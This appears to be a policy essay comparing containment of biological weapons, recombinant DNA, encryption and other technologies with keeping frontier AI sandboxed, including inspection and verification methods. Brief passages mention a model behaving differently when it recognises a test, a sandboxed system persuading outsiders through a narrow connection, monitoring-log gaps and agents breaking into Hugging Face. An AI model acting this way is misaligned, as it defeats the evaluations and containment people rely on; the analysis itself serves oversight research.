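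A government review had found little military need for biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that because biological weapons are cheap, developing them showed poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Public anger also helped end the American programme, after a nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

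The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids the countries that joined it to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which supposedly made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described plants designed to produce hundreds of tons of anthrax in a year of war. Some of his claims are hard to check. But Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, had already revealed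 much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. The laboratory may have released less than a gram of spores. Alibek later heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and forgotten to replace it.

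The Soviet government continued the programme and, according to Alibek, moved production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after much less harmful accidents in 2026, which they had disclosed to the public. The people of Sverdlovsk did not know the programme existed, so they could not demand a pause.

Military need does not explain why the two countries chose differently, since both had nuclear weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas attribute much of the expansion to ambitious scientists who sought state funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He also wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which had fallen far behind the West's after the state suppressed genetics for decades.

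Many Soviet officials also assumed that Nixon was lying and that the American programme had continued in secret. Inspections might have corrected that belief, although a government determined to cheat would have been unlikely to welcome them. Secrecy probably does more to explain why the Soviet programme lasted than why it began. Soviet critics had no chance to argue against it in public, whereas American scientists, journalists and members of Congress could debate germ warfare openly, and Nixon gained politically by ending the American programme.

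The American decision weakens two premises, because the funder saw little to gain from going further and its rival's huge secret programme never produced a visible advantage. The Soviet decision supports the premise about rivalry, although the American programme that officials were racing against no longer existed.

Biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do. They need no scarce material, the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and some pathogens spread on their own once released. But no company was selling the biological weapons that Nixon renounced in 1969, and American drug makers could keep earning money from microbes afterwards. An AI developer that renounced its most dangerous models might be giving up its best product.

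## Precedents in civilian technology: recombinant DNA and encryption

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy a new gene and produce the protein it encodes. Unlike the germ weapons that Nixon gave up, it attracted private investors almost from the start. In the early 1970s some researchers feared that the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections, while others expected them to produce cheap medicines. This is the closest historical parallel to a sandboxed AI, because for several years scientists kept the bacteria in contained laboratories while companies waited to use them.

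### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and the laboratory never carried it out. Most laboratories took few precautions then. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes scientists handling viruses on open tables and drawing up cultures by mouth through a pipette plugged with cotton. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy.

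Two years later another of Berg's students worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Their success showed that the technique could move animal genes into bacteria, which alarmed some biologists and excited others.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science would lose some worthwhile work because of the delay. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

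Scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the pause lasted only about seven months, that everyone knew a conference would review it, and that nobody yet had a product to sell.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous. NIH issued detailed guidelines based on this principle in the summer of 1976.

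### How an experiment got its level

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some work. At P3, the air pressure inside the laboratory was lower than outside, so air flowed inward. At P4, scientists worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets in an isolated facility.

Three further levels covered biological containment, the use of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. EK1 was *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain or the DNA that carried the foreign gene, so that the gene had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving in ordinary surroundings. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people. Cannell's plan to raise AI agents that have never heard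 of computers is similar because it makes the system itself less able to function outside the sandbox.

A researcher found the required levels by looking up where the foreign DNA came from. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the rules, of which these are examples:

| Foreign DNA put into *E. coli* | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Mixed fragments from primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
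| Mixed fragments from birds | P3 with EK2 |
| A harmless bird gene, at least 99% pure | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Mixed fragments from ordinary plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Mixed fragments from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because its genes might work in the human body and because primate tissue may carry viruses that infect people. Mixed fragments needed stricter containment than a pure gene because nobody knew what was in them. Because no EK3 bacteria existed yet, anyone using mixed human DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. NIH prohibited some experiments, including cloning the genes for the deadliest toxins and deliberately releasing any modified organism into the environment.

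Because the dangers were speculative, the guidelines also required containment to start high and come down only when "substantial relevant information" justified it. NIH specified the containment in detail but only vaguely described the evidence that would change it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee that drafted and revised the guidelines, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a clear procedure for revision was a bigger problem than the initial strictness. Without a clear procedure, any proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

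### Genentech and the race for insulin

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The university argued that owning the patent would help it keep use of the technique safe. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence that ownership had this effect. In 1976, the year NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to sell products made with recombinant DNA.

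Human insulin was the obvious first product because diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Three teams raced to make it in bacteria, and the guidelines affected all of them. A UCSF team cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach became public and led to questions in the Senate. A Harvard team wanted to use DNA from human cells, which required P4 containment, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. There it found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples.

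Genentech's partners built the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of using natural human DNA. A synthetic gene of known sequence could not carry a hidden virus, so it faced much lighter containment requirements. Genentech was also not bound by the guidelines because it had no NIH grant. Its bacteria produced human insulin in August 1978. The containment rules slowed the teams using natural human DNA and gave an advantage to the team with a safer method, which is roughly what a good safety rule should do.

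Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980 at $35 each. The price passed $80 within an hour, although the company had no product on the market. Its partner, the American drug company Eli Lilly, won approval to sell Genentech's insulin two years later.

Investors could profit from insulin without releasing the bacteria that made it, because the bacteria could stay in a closed tank and only the purified protein had to leave. On the scale of access, this resembles an AI that gives only vetted answers. Investors wanted bigger tanks and faster approval, but they had little reason to ask for an end to containment.

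### The gap for private companies

NIH could enforce the guidelines only on institutions that took its money, though other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have covered companies, but none reached the floor of either house. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

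NIH then offered companies a voluntary scheme. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Companies also asked permission before growing modified bacteria in batches of more than ten litres, as grant holders had to do under the guidelines. NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and other proteins. By agreeing to these reviews, companies gave Congress less reason to pass a law. Walters writes that Fredrickson was pleased the committee had helped to prevent delays between laboratory and factory. It is a little worrying that someone responsible for containment was pleased about this, though it may only mean that the reviews were competent and quick.

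The rules had real force for grant holders. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. This case also fits the premise that funders can overrule the guards, but here the funder supported containment.

Some cities went further than Congress. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

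Cambridge later passed safety laws that also bound companies. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, an account of research by the historian Robin Scheffler, reports that Biogen and other local firms stayed, partly because clear rules gave them the certainty they needed to grow. The theory that rivals gain when others are cautious would predict that these firms moved elsewhere. But the nearby universities were also a strong attraction, so the case does not show that companies would accept strict rules anywhere.

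### Evidence or money?

The loosening took about three and a half years. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot record the main steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for the safest, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain in about 80% of all studies |
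| November 1980 | Lower containment for more experiments, and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules with fewer approvals, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Officials and many scientists say that NIH loosened the rules because the evidence had changed. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. To test one of the original fears, NIH scientists also put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By 1983, Talbot could point to ten years of work in thousands of laboratories without a demonstrated hazard.

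In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, the historian Susan Wright (2016) argues instead that the dispute ended because powerful interests prevailed, including companies, governments and scientists themselves, and not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. In a 1986 article, she found that the agreement at the Falmouth workshop was narrower than its public summary suggested. The participants doubted that K-12 could cause an epidemic, but some still worried that it might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut.

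The timing fits both accounts. The workshop and the first draft of looser rules date from 1977, before Genentech made insulin, but the broadest exemptions came after its share sale. Britain had trade unionists on its advisory committee and at first followed a different policy, but it later loosened its controls too. Wright attributes that to worries about international competition, but new evidence about the bacteria could also explain it, since the evidence would have applied equally in both countries.

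Some of the scientists who had first urged caution later wanted looser rules so that they could get on with their own experiments, not because investors pressed them. Maxine Singer, who worked for the government and had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining by early 1979 that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. David Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter, and in 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. Yet in February 1982, at the height of the biotechnology boom, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory, which suggests that it was not simply doing what industry wanted.

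The evidence probably made loosening reasonable, and commercial interest probably made it faster and broader. For K-12, the evidence came close enough to the "substantial relevant information" the guidelines called for that the loosening hardly counts as erosion, though the evidence for some other exemptions was weaker. People can be right to loosen containment even under commercial pressure. Walters estimates that the original caution delayed the field by two or three years at most, which seems justified by what the field learned.

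AI developers will find it harder to gather such evidence. The E. coli K-12 that NIH exempted in 1981 was essentially the strain it had restricted in 1976, so every safe experiment in between was evidence for exempting it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and an old model's safety record is weaker evidence about the new one. Unlike bacteria, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

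The pressure changed once a product had to be used outside the laboratory. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, developed bacteria to protect crops from frost, and these had no use in a tank. NIH approved a field test in 1983, but opponents delayed it in court. In 1985 the company injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission, and the Environmental Protection Agency later fined it. The authorised test went ahead in 1987 and caused no known harm. The case is small, but it suggests that investors' patience with containment depends heavily on whether a product can make money while contained.

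### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export them. In this case companies wanted to release the technology, but the government wanted to contain it because it feared losing its ability to read foreign communications.

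Software makers could easily get export permission only for weak products, typically those with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French researcher using about 120 workstations and two larger computers found one in eight days. Many companies did not want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rules also weakened some products sold in the United States.

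In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block police access while keeping the encryption. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip.

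Industry mainly argued that the controls only helped foreign competitors. The facts supported this well. The mathematics was public, and Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread abroad in 1991. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. AI developers make the same argument about their rivals, but they need to show that those rivals already have something as dangerous, not just that they might build it soon.

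President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. The government thus widened access even though its written condition had not been met, as the argument about funders predicts.

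But the result is hard to call a failure. Spies and police lost some access, and police still complain about it, but people could bank and shop online more safely. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, after most members of its committee had seen classified evidence. Weak encryption was itself a danger that outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

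### Gene-edited babies

Restraint has lasted longer with heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost unanimously condemned him because the editing was imprecise and there were safer ways to protect the girls from infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime.

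In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries. Of the 96 with relevant documents, 75 prohibited using a genetically edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of these allowed possible exceptions. None expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials that would use edited embryos in this way.

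A breach of the norm therefore led to tighter rules. But the temptation has been fairly weak, because parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Private investors have now begun to fund embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco startup, had raised $30 million to research it, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among the backers. The company says it will not go ahead with the product, which most countries forbid, unless research shows the technique to be safe, but the company itself will judge whether that condition has been met.

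### Risky virus research

The US government has twice paused gain-of-function research, a common name for research that could make viruses more dangerous. Scientists do this research to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but a modified virus could start one if it escaped. In 2014, dozens of government laboratory workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily.

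The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. This met the 2014 condition that officials first adopt a new policy, but it did not show that the experiments had become safer. In 2019 *Science* reported that the government had approved two influenza projects under the new review without announcing the approvals.

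President Trump ordered a second pause in May 2025. He told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it in the United States until his science office had written a stricter policy. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and some scientists complained that the list included ordinary research on tuberculosis. The September deadline for the new policy passed without one, so researchers had to keep waiting.

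Both pauses worked through federal funding, so they did not cover privately funded laboratories, just as the NIH guidelines had not covered companies. Trump's order asked for a plan to close that gap. The gap has mattered less for viruses than it would for AI, because the government pays for most of this research and few companies expect to sell the results. The same administration told the Pentagon to accept imperfectly aligned AI but was willing to stop virus experiments, probably because it did not think stopping would make it lose a race.

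### A survey of resisted temptations

The research group AI Impacts has looked for such cases systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm that would mostly fall on others. The developer in the earlier hypothetical example is in that position.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. The list of cases in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and attributes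 the restraint in pursuing it partly to scientists. Such restraint suggests that a large incentive does not make a technology inevitable.

The project collects only cases in which people held back, so it cannot show how often they do. Ten such cases could come from 20 temptations or from 2,000. People who cite the atomic bomb as proof that nobody ever holds back make the opposite mistake, generalizing from a case in which restraint failed.

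Whoever pays for a technology also may not receive its value. A cooler planet might be worth trillions, but no company could charge everyone who benefited, so geoengineering is weak evidence of how investors behave when they expect a return. Challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, are a better test. In 2020, a vaccine maker that proved its product months before its rivals could have earned billions, and thousands of people volunteered to be infected. The leading companies still ran conventional trials. They may have had ethical doubts, but they also needed approval from regulators who wanted evidence from tens of thousands of people, and infection was so widespread that conventional trials produced that evidence within months.

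## What lets a containment regime survive competition

A company that ran a conventional vaccine trial in 2020 could be fairly sure that its main competitors would too, because they all needed approval from the same few regulators. States have no regulator above them, so a state that limits a dangerous technology must check for itself whether its rivals are limiting it too, and those rivals must agree to be inspected.

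### Inspection and exposure

Two rival states that both build up their forces often end up poorer and no stronger relative to each other, so both should prefer a deal to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom make one because inspections carry their own risk. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of deals, by opening its bases and factories to inspectors. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

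Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming.

Coe and Vaynman express the need for thoroughness as an inequality. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

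λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides, which is the most that one could offer the other for complying. *G* is what a cheat would gain by arming, and *k* is the cost of trying. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, inspectors must notice 44% of attempts if λ is 10%, and 76% if λ is 15%. Inspection therefore has to be closer when a state can cheat faster. A developer could connect a finished model to the internet in minutes, whereas an army needs months or years to build missiles.

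Iraq shows how inspections can conflict with a government's need for security. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it allowed never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them in order to watch Germany. The great powers were able to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

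The model assumes that some reward would persuade a state to stay unarmed. That may not have been true of Stalin, who by Gromyko's account would never have given up the bomb.

### How easy a technology is to inspect

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Katzke and Futerman rely on a 2023 theory by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, that has two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It is high for battleships, which look nothing like cargo ships, and low for a plant that can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

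When military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look more closely, and when the technology is in wide use, closer inspection exposes more secrets. Agreement is therefore hardest when both conditions hold. Military and civilian versions can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets looked so much like missiles. By the early 1970s new missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspectors.

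The table applies the two variables to the earlier precedents. Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so the rows for gene technology and encryption extend their theory.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Low: the same plants can make fuel or bomb material | Low: power stations and a few strategic weapons | Countries accepted intrusive inspections |
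| Biological agents | Low: the same equipment makes vaccines or weapons | High in medicine and industry | A treaty without inspectors, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Recombinant DNA | Low, for the same reason | Low in 1975, high later | National rules, which NIH loosened |
| Heritable genome editing | Hardly matters, since no army is known to want it | Low | National bans, mostly intact |
| Encryption | Low: banks and armies can use the same mathematics | High | Export controls, which the US government largely gave up |

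Countries could tolerate nuclear inspections because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or other industries. Encryption fits the theory too, though export controls would have been hard to sustain anyway once foreign firms sold strong encryption products. The theory does not explain the restraint over gene technology, where governments and funders enforced rules on their own scientists and no rival army seemed likely to benefit. A country can restrain a technology at home even if it could never verify a treaty about it.

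### Where sandboxed AI belongs

Katzke and Futerman accept that general-purpose AI has the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, so outsiders could tell it from most civilian AI work. No economy would depend on the system until it was finished. A state could protect its other secrets by running its military AI at separate sites, and would probably tolerate some exposure because the treaty would be so valuable.

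Today's frontier models fit this description badly. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, was also its flagship product. Developers train such models on much the same chips that serve their customers, and they are building enormous data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Satellite images of a data centre can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Automated research makes the two even harder to tell apart, since thousands of AI agents running experiments use computing in much the same way as agents working for customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing.

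A sealed sandbox has no customers, no military users and no outside connection, so inspecting it would reveal few secrets besides the experiment itself. As a developer raises the system's level of access, more firms and agencies come to depend on it, and inspectors would see more of their business. Rivals would therefore find it easiest to agree on limits before release, when the funders have also earned least from the system.

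### What an inspector could check

An inspector would want to know whether a system is still at the level of access its developer declared. Computing use is the easiest thing to check from outside, because chips need electricity and cooling. Suppose a site runs 100,000 AI chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 65 million, the inspector can ask about the other 7 million, which could have kept about 29,000 chips busy for ten days. The inspector learns little from these totals about how a model works, but also can't tell from them what the chips computed.

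A sealed sandbox should have no outside connection, and inspectors can check for one by tracing network cables and searching for radio equipment. If the developer needs a connection to get answers out, limiting its speed makes the model harder to steal. At one megabit per second, one terabyte of weights would take about three months to transfer. A short message would still take only an instant, so the limit would not stop a system from persuading or instructing someone outside.

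Access logs record who used the system, when, and with which tools. They are the best evidence of gradual erosion, such as a temporary exception that became permanent. They also reveal the most about a developer's research, so a company or a state would be least willing to show them to a rival. The developer could also falsify them, unless it deposits a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body so that later changes can be detected. Even unfalsified logs can have gaps, as METR and Redwood Research found when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring.

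The location of the weights is the hardest to establish. An inspector can confirm that the right model is on site by comparing the file with a fingerprint recorded earlier, but no test can prove that no second copy exists elsewhere. To be confident of that, inspectors have to rely on network limits, guards and employees willing to report a secret copy. Katzke and Futerman propose combining several imperfect methods, including whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips.

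These checks concern a promise about access and don't show that the system is safe. The tools are also immature. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that government and industry build test facilities for verification hardware and a fully verifiable data centre.

### Patient money, liability and trusts

Inspection can reassure a rival that a sandbox is still closed, but it doesn't make the developer's investors more patient. One remedy is patient capital, which is money from funders who can wait a long time for a return, such as endowments or governments. Its terms would set no deadline for restructuring the company or listing its shares. In the earlier invented example, though, a lower discount rate made waiting worthwhile for the developer only if it had no rival. Patient capital is also scarce compared with what frontier developers spend.

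Uncapped liability is a much stronger deterrent in theory. If the developer in the example had to pay the full 5,000 after an accident, releasing now would be worth −155 to it, while waiting would be worth 34 even with the rival. But the threat works only if the developer or its insurers could pay. Governments that want an industry to grow have sometimes limited liability instead. Since 1957, an American law has capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Requiring developers to hold insurance or reserves before releasing a dangerous model would make liability more credible and give insurers a reason to examine the safeguards.

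A purpose trust holds shares for a stated aim instead of for particular people. When the founder of the clothing company Patagonia gave it away in 2022, such a trust received all the voting shares, about 2% of the total, to protect the company's environmental aims. An AI developer could give a trust the final say on release. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation are partial versions of this, but Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule its trust, and the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. Better terms could fix both faults but would not pay the computing bills or stop staff from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

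### Laws that bind the government too

Licensing would take the release decision away from the company that profits from it. *Certified Safe* models its scheme on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before starting a large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would permit release only if the results met every requirement. The developer would have to accept specific safety conditions before knowing whether the finished model met them, which the loosely worded promises of 2026 did not require.

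American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, on more than ten million flights a year. But regulators know a great deal about why aircraft crash, and nobody knows as much about why AI systems fail. A company might also evade an approval scheme for AI by using an unapproved model internally.

A short deadline for review also helps whoever wants a release, because the regulator must find a reason to refuse before time runs out. After an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days.

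A licence offers little protection against the government that issues it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, so a safety rule reliably binds the Pentagon only if Congress writes it into law. Congress could require human judgment over lethal force, or bar officials from punishing a supplier for keeping a safeguard. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to go further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, so he would probably veto such a bill.

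Under a containment treaty, a country also promises other countries that it will keep its AI development sandboxed, but most arms treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. A treaty without inspectors, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, may restrain mainly the countries that intended to comply.

### Pacing, audits and the talks with China

Several efforts address rivalry more directly, with very different legal force:

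| Effort | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | None | A request to a government whose president opposes controls |
| Amodei's pacing proposal, September | None beyond the companies' own promises | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
| White House accord, September | None | Six companies have signed |
| Illinois's audit law | State law | Congress could override it |
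| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | The European Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models |
| US-China dialogue | None | Talks have begun, without a treaty |

More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP found the request vague and proposed a narrower version, in which policymakers would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. A developer that passed a threshold would have incentives to shift staff and computing towards safety research or wider use of existing AI. That could slow the race to build the next model, but it would not keep the current one in its sandbox. It might even speed up release, since IFP counts wider use as a benefit.

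In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators address the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm can race unseen until it deploys a new system. But they can help only if they are allowed to tell others what they find, and a company that invited them can also ask them to leave. Coordinating the pace is harder still, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law unless the government permits it.

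The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Voluntary rules can reduce rivalry if each company sees the others keeping them. No court can enforce the accord, so its rules are most likely to fail when one company thinks another is about to break them.

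A state law is more durable than a company's own policy, because the company can't rewrite the law when a rival speeds up. But Congress could override Illinois's audit law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Abiri calls unprecedented. The ban did not become law.

The EU has the strongest regulatory powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic based on its annualized third-quarter revenue. However, the AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a company could avoid a dispute by keeping a model out of Europe.

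Only the dialogue with China includes the rival that American officials cite most often. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements of talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for a deliberate American operation.

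In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing models before release is close to the purpose of a sandbox, but sharing test methods commits neither country to wait for the results. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

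### Would caution hand the lead to the careless?

Critics of containment measures argue that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will overtake them, and the most powerful systems will belong to the people who worry least. This objection is strong against any limit that binds only the developers who accept it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its rivals were willing to supply the same kind of AI.

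Part of Abiri's answer is that good regulation need not slow anyone down, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The biotechnology firms that stayed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, fit that claim. But a rule that keeps a finished model in a sandbox for another year slows its developer down, even if clear rules attract investment.

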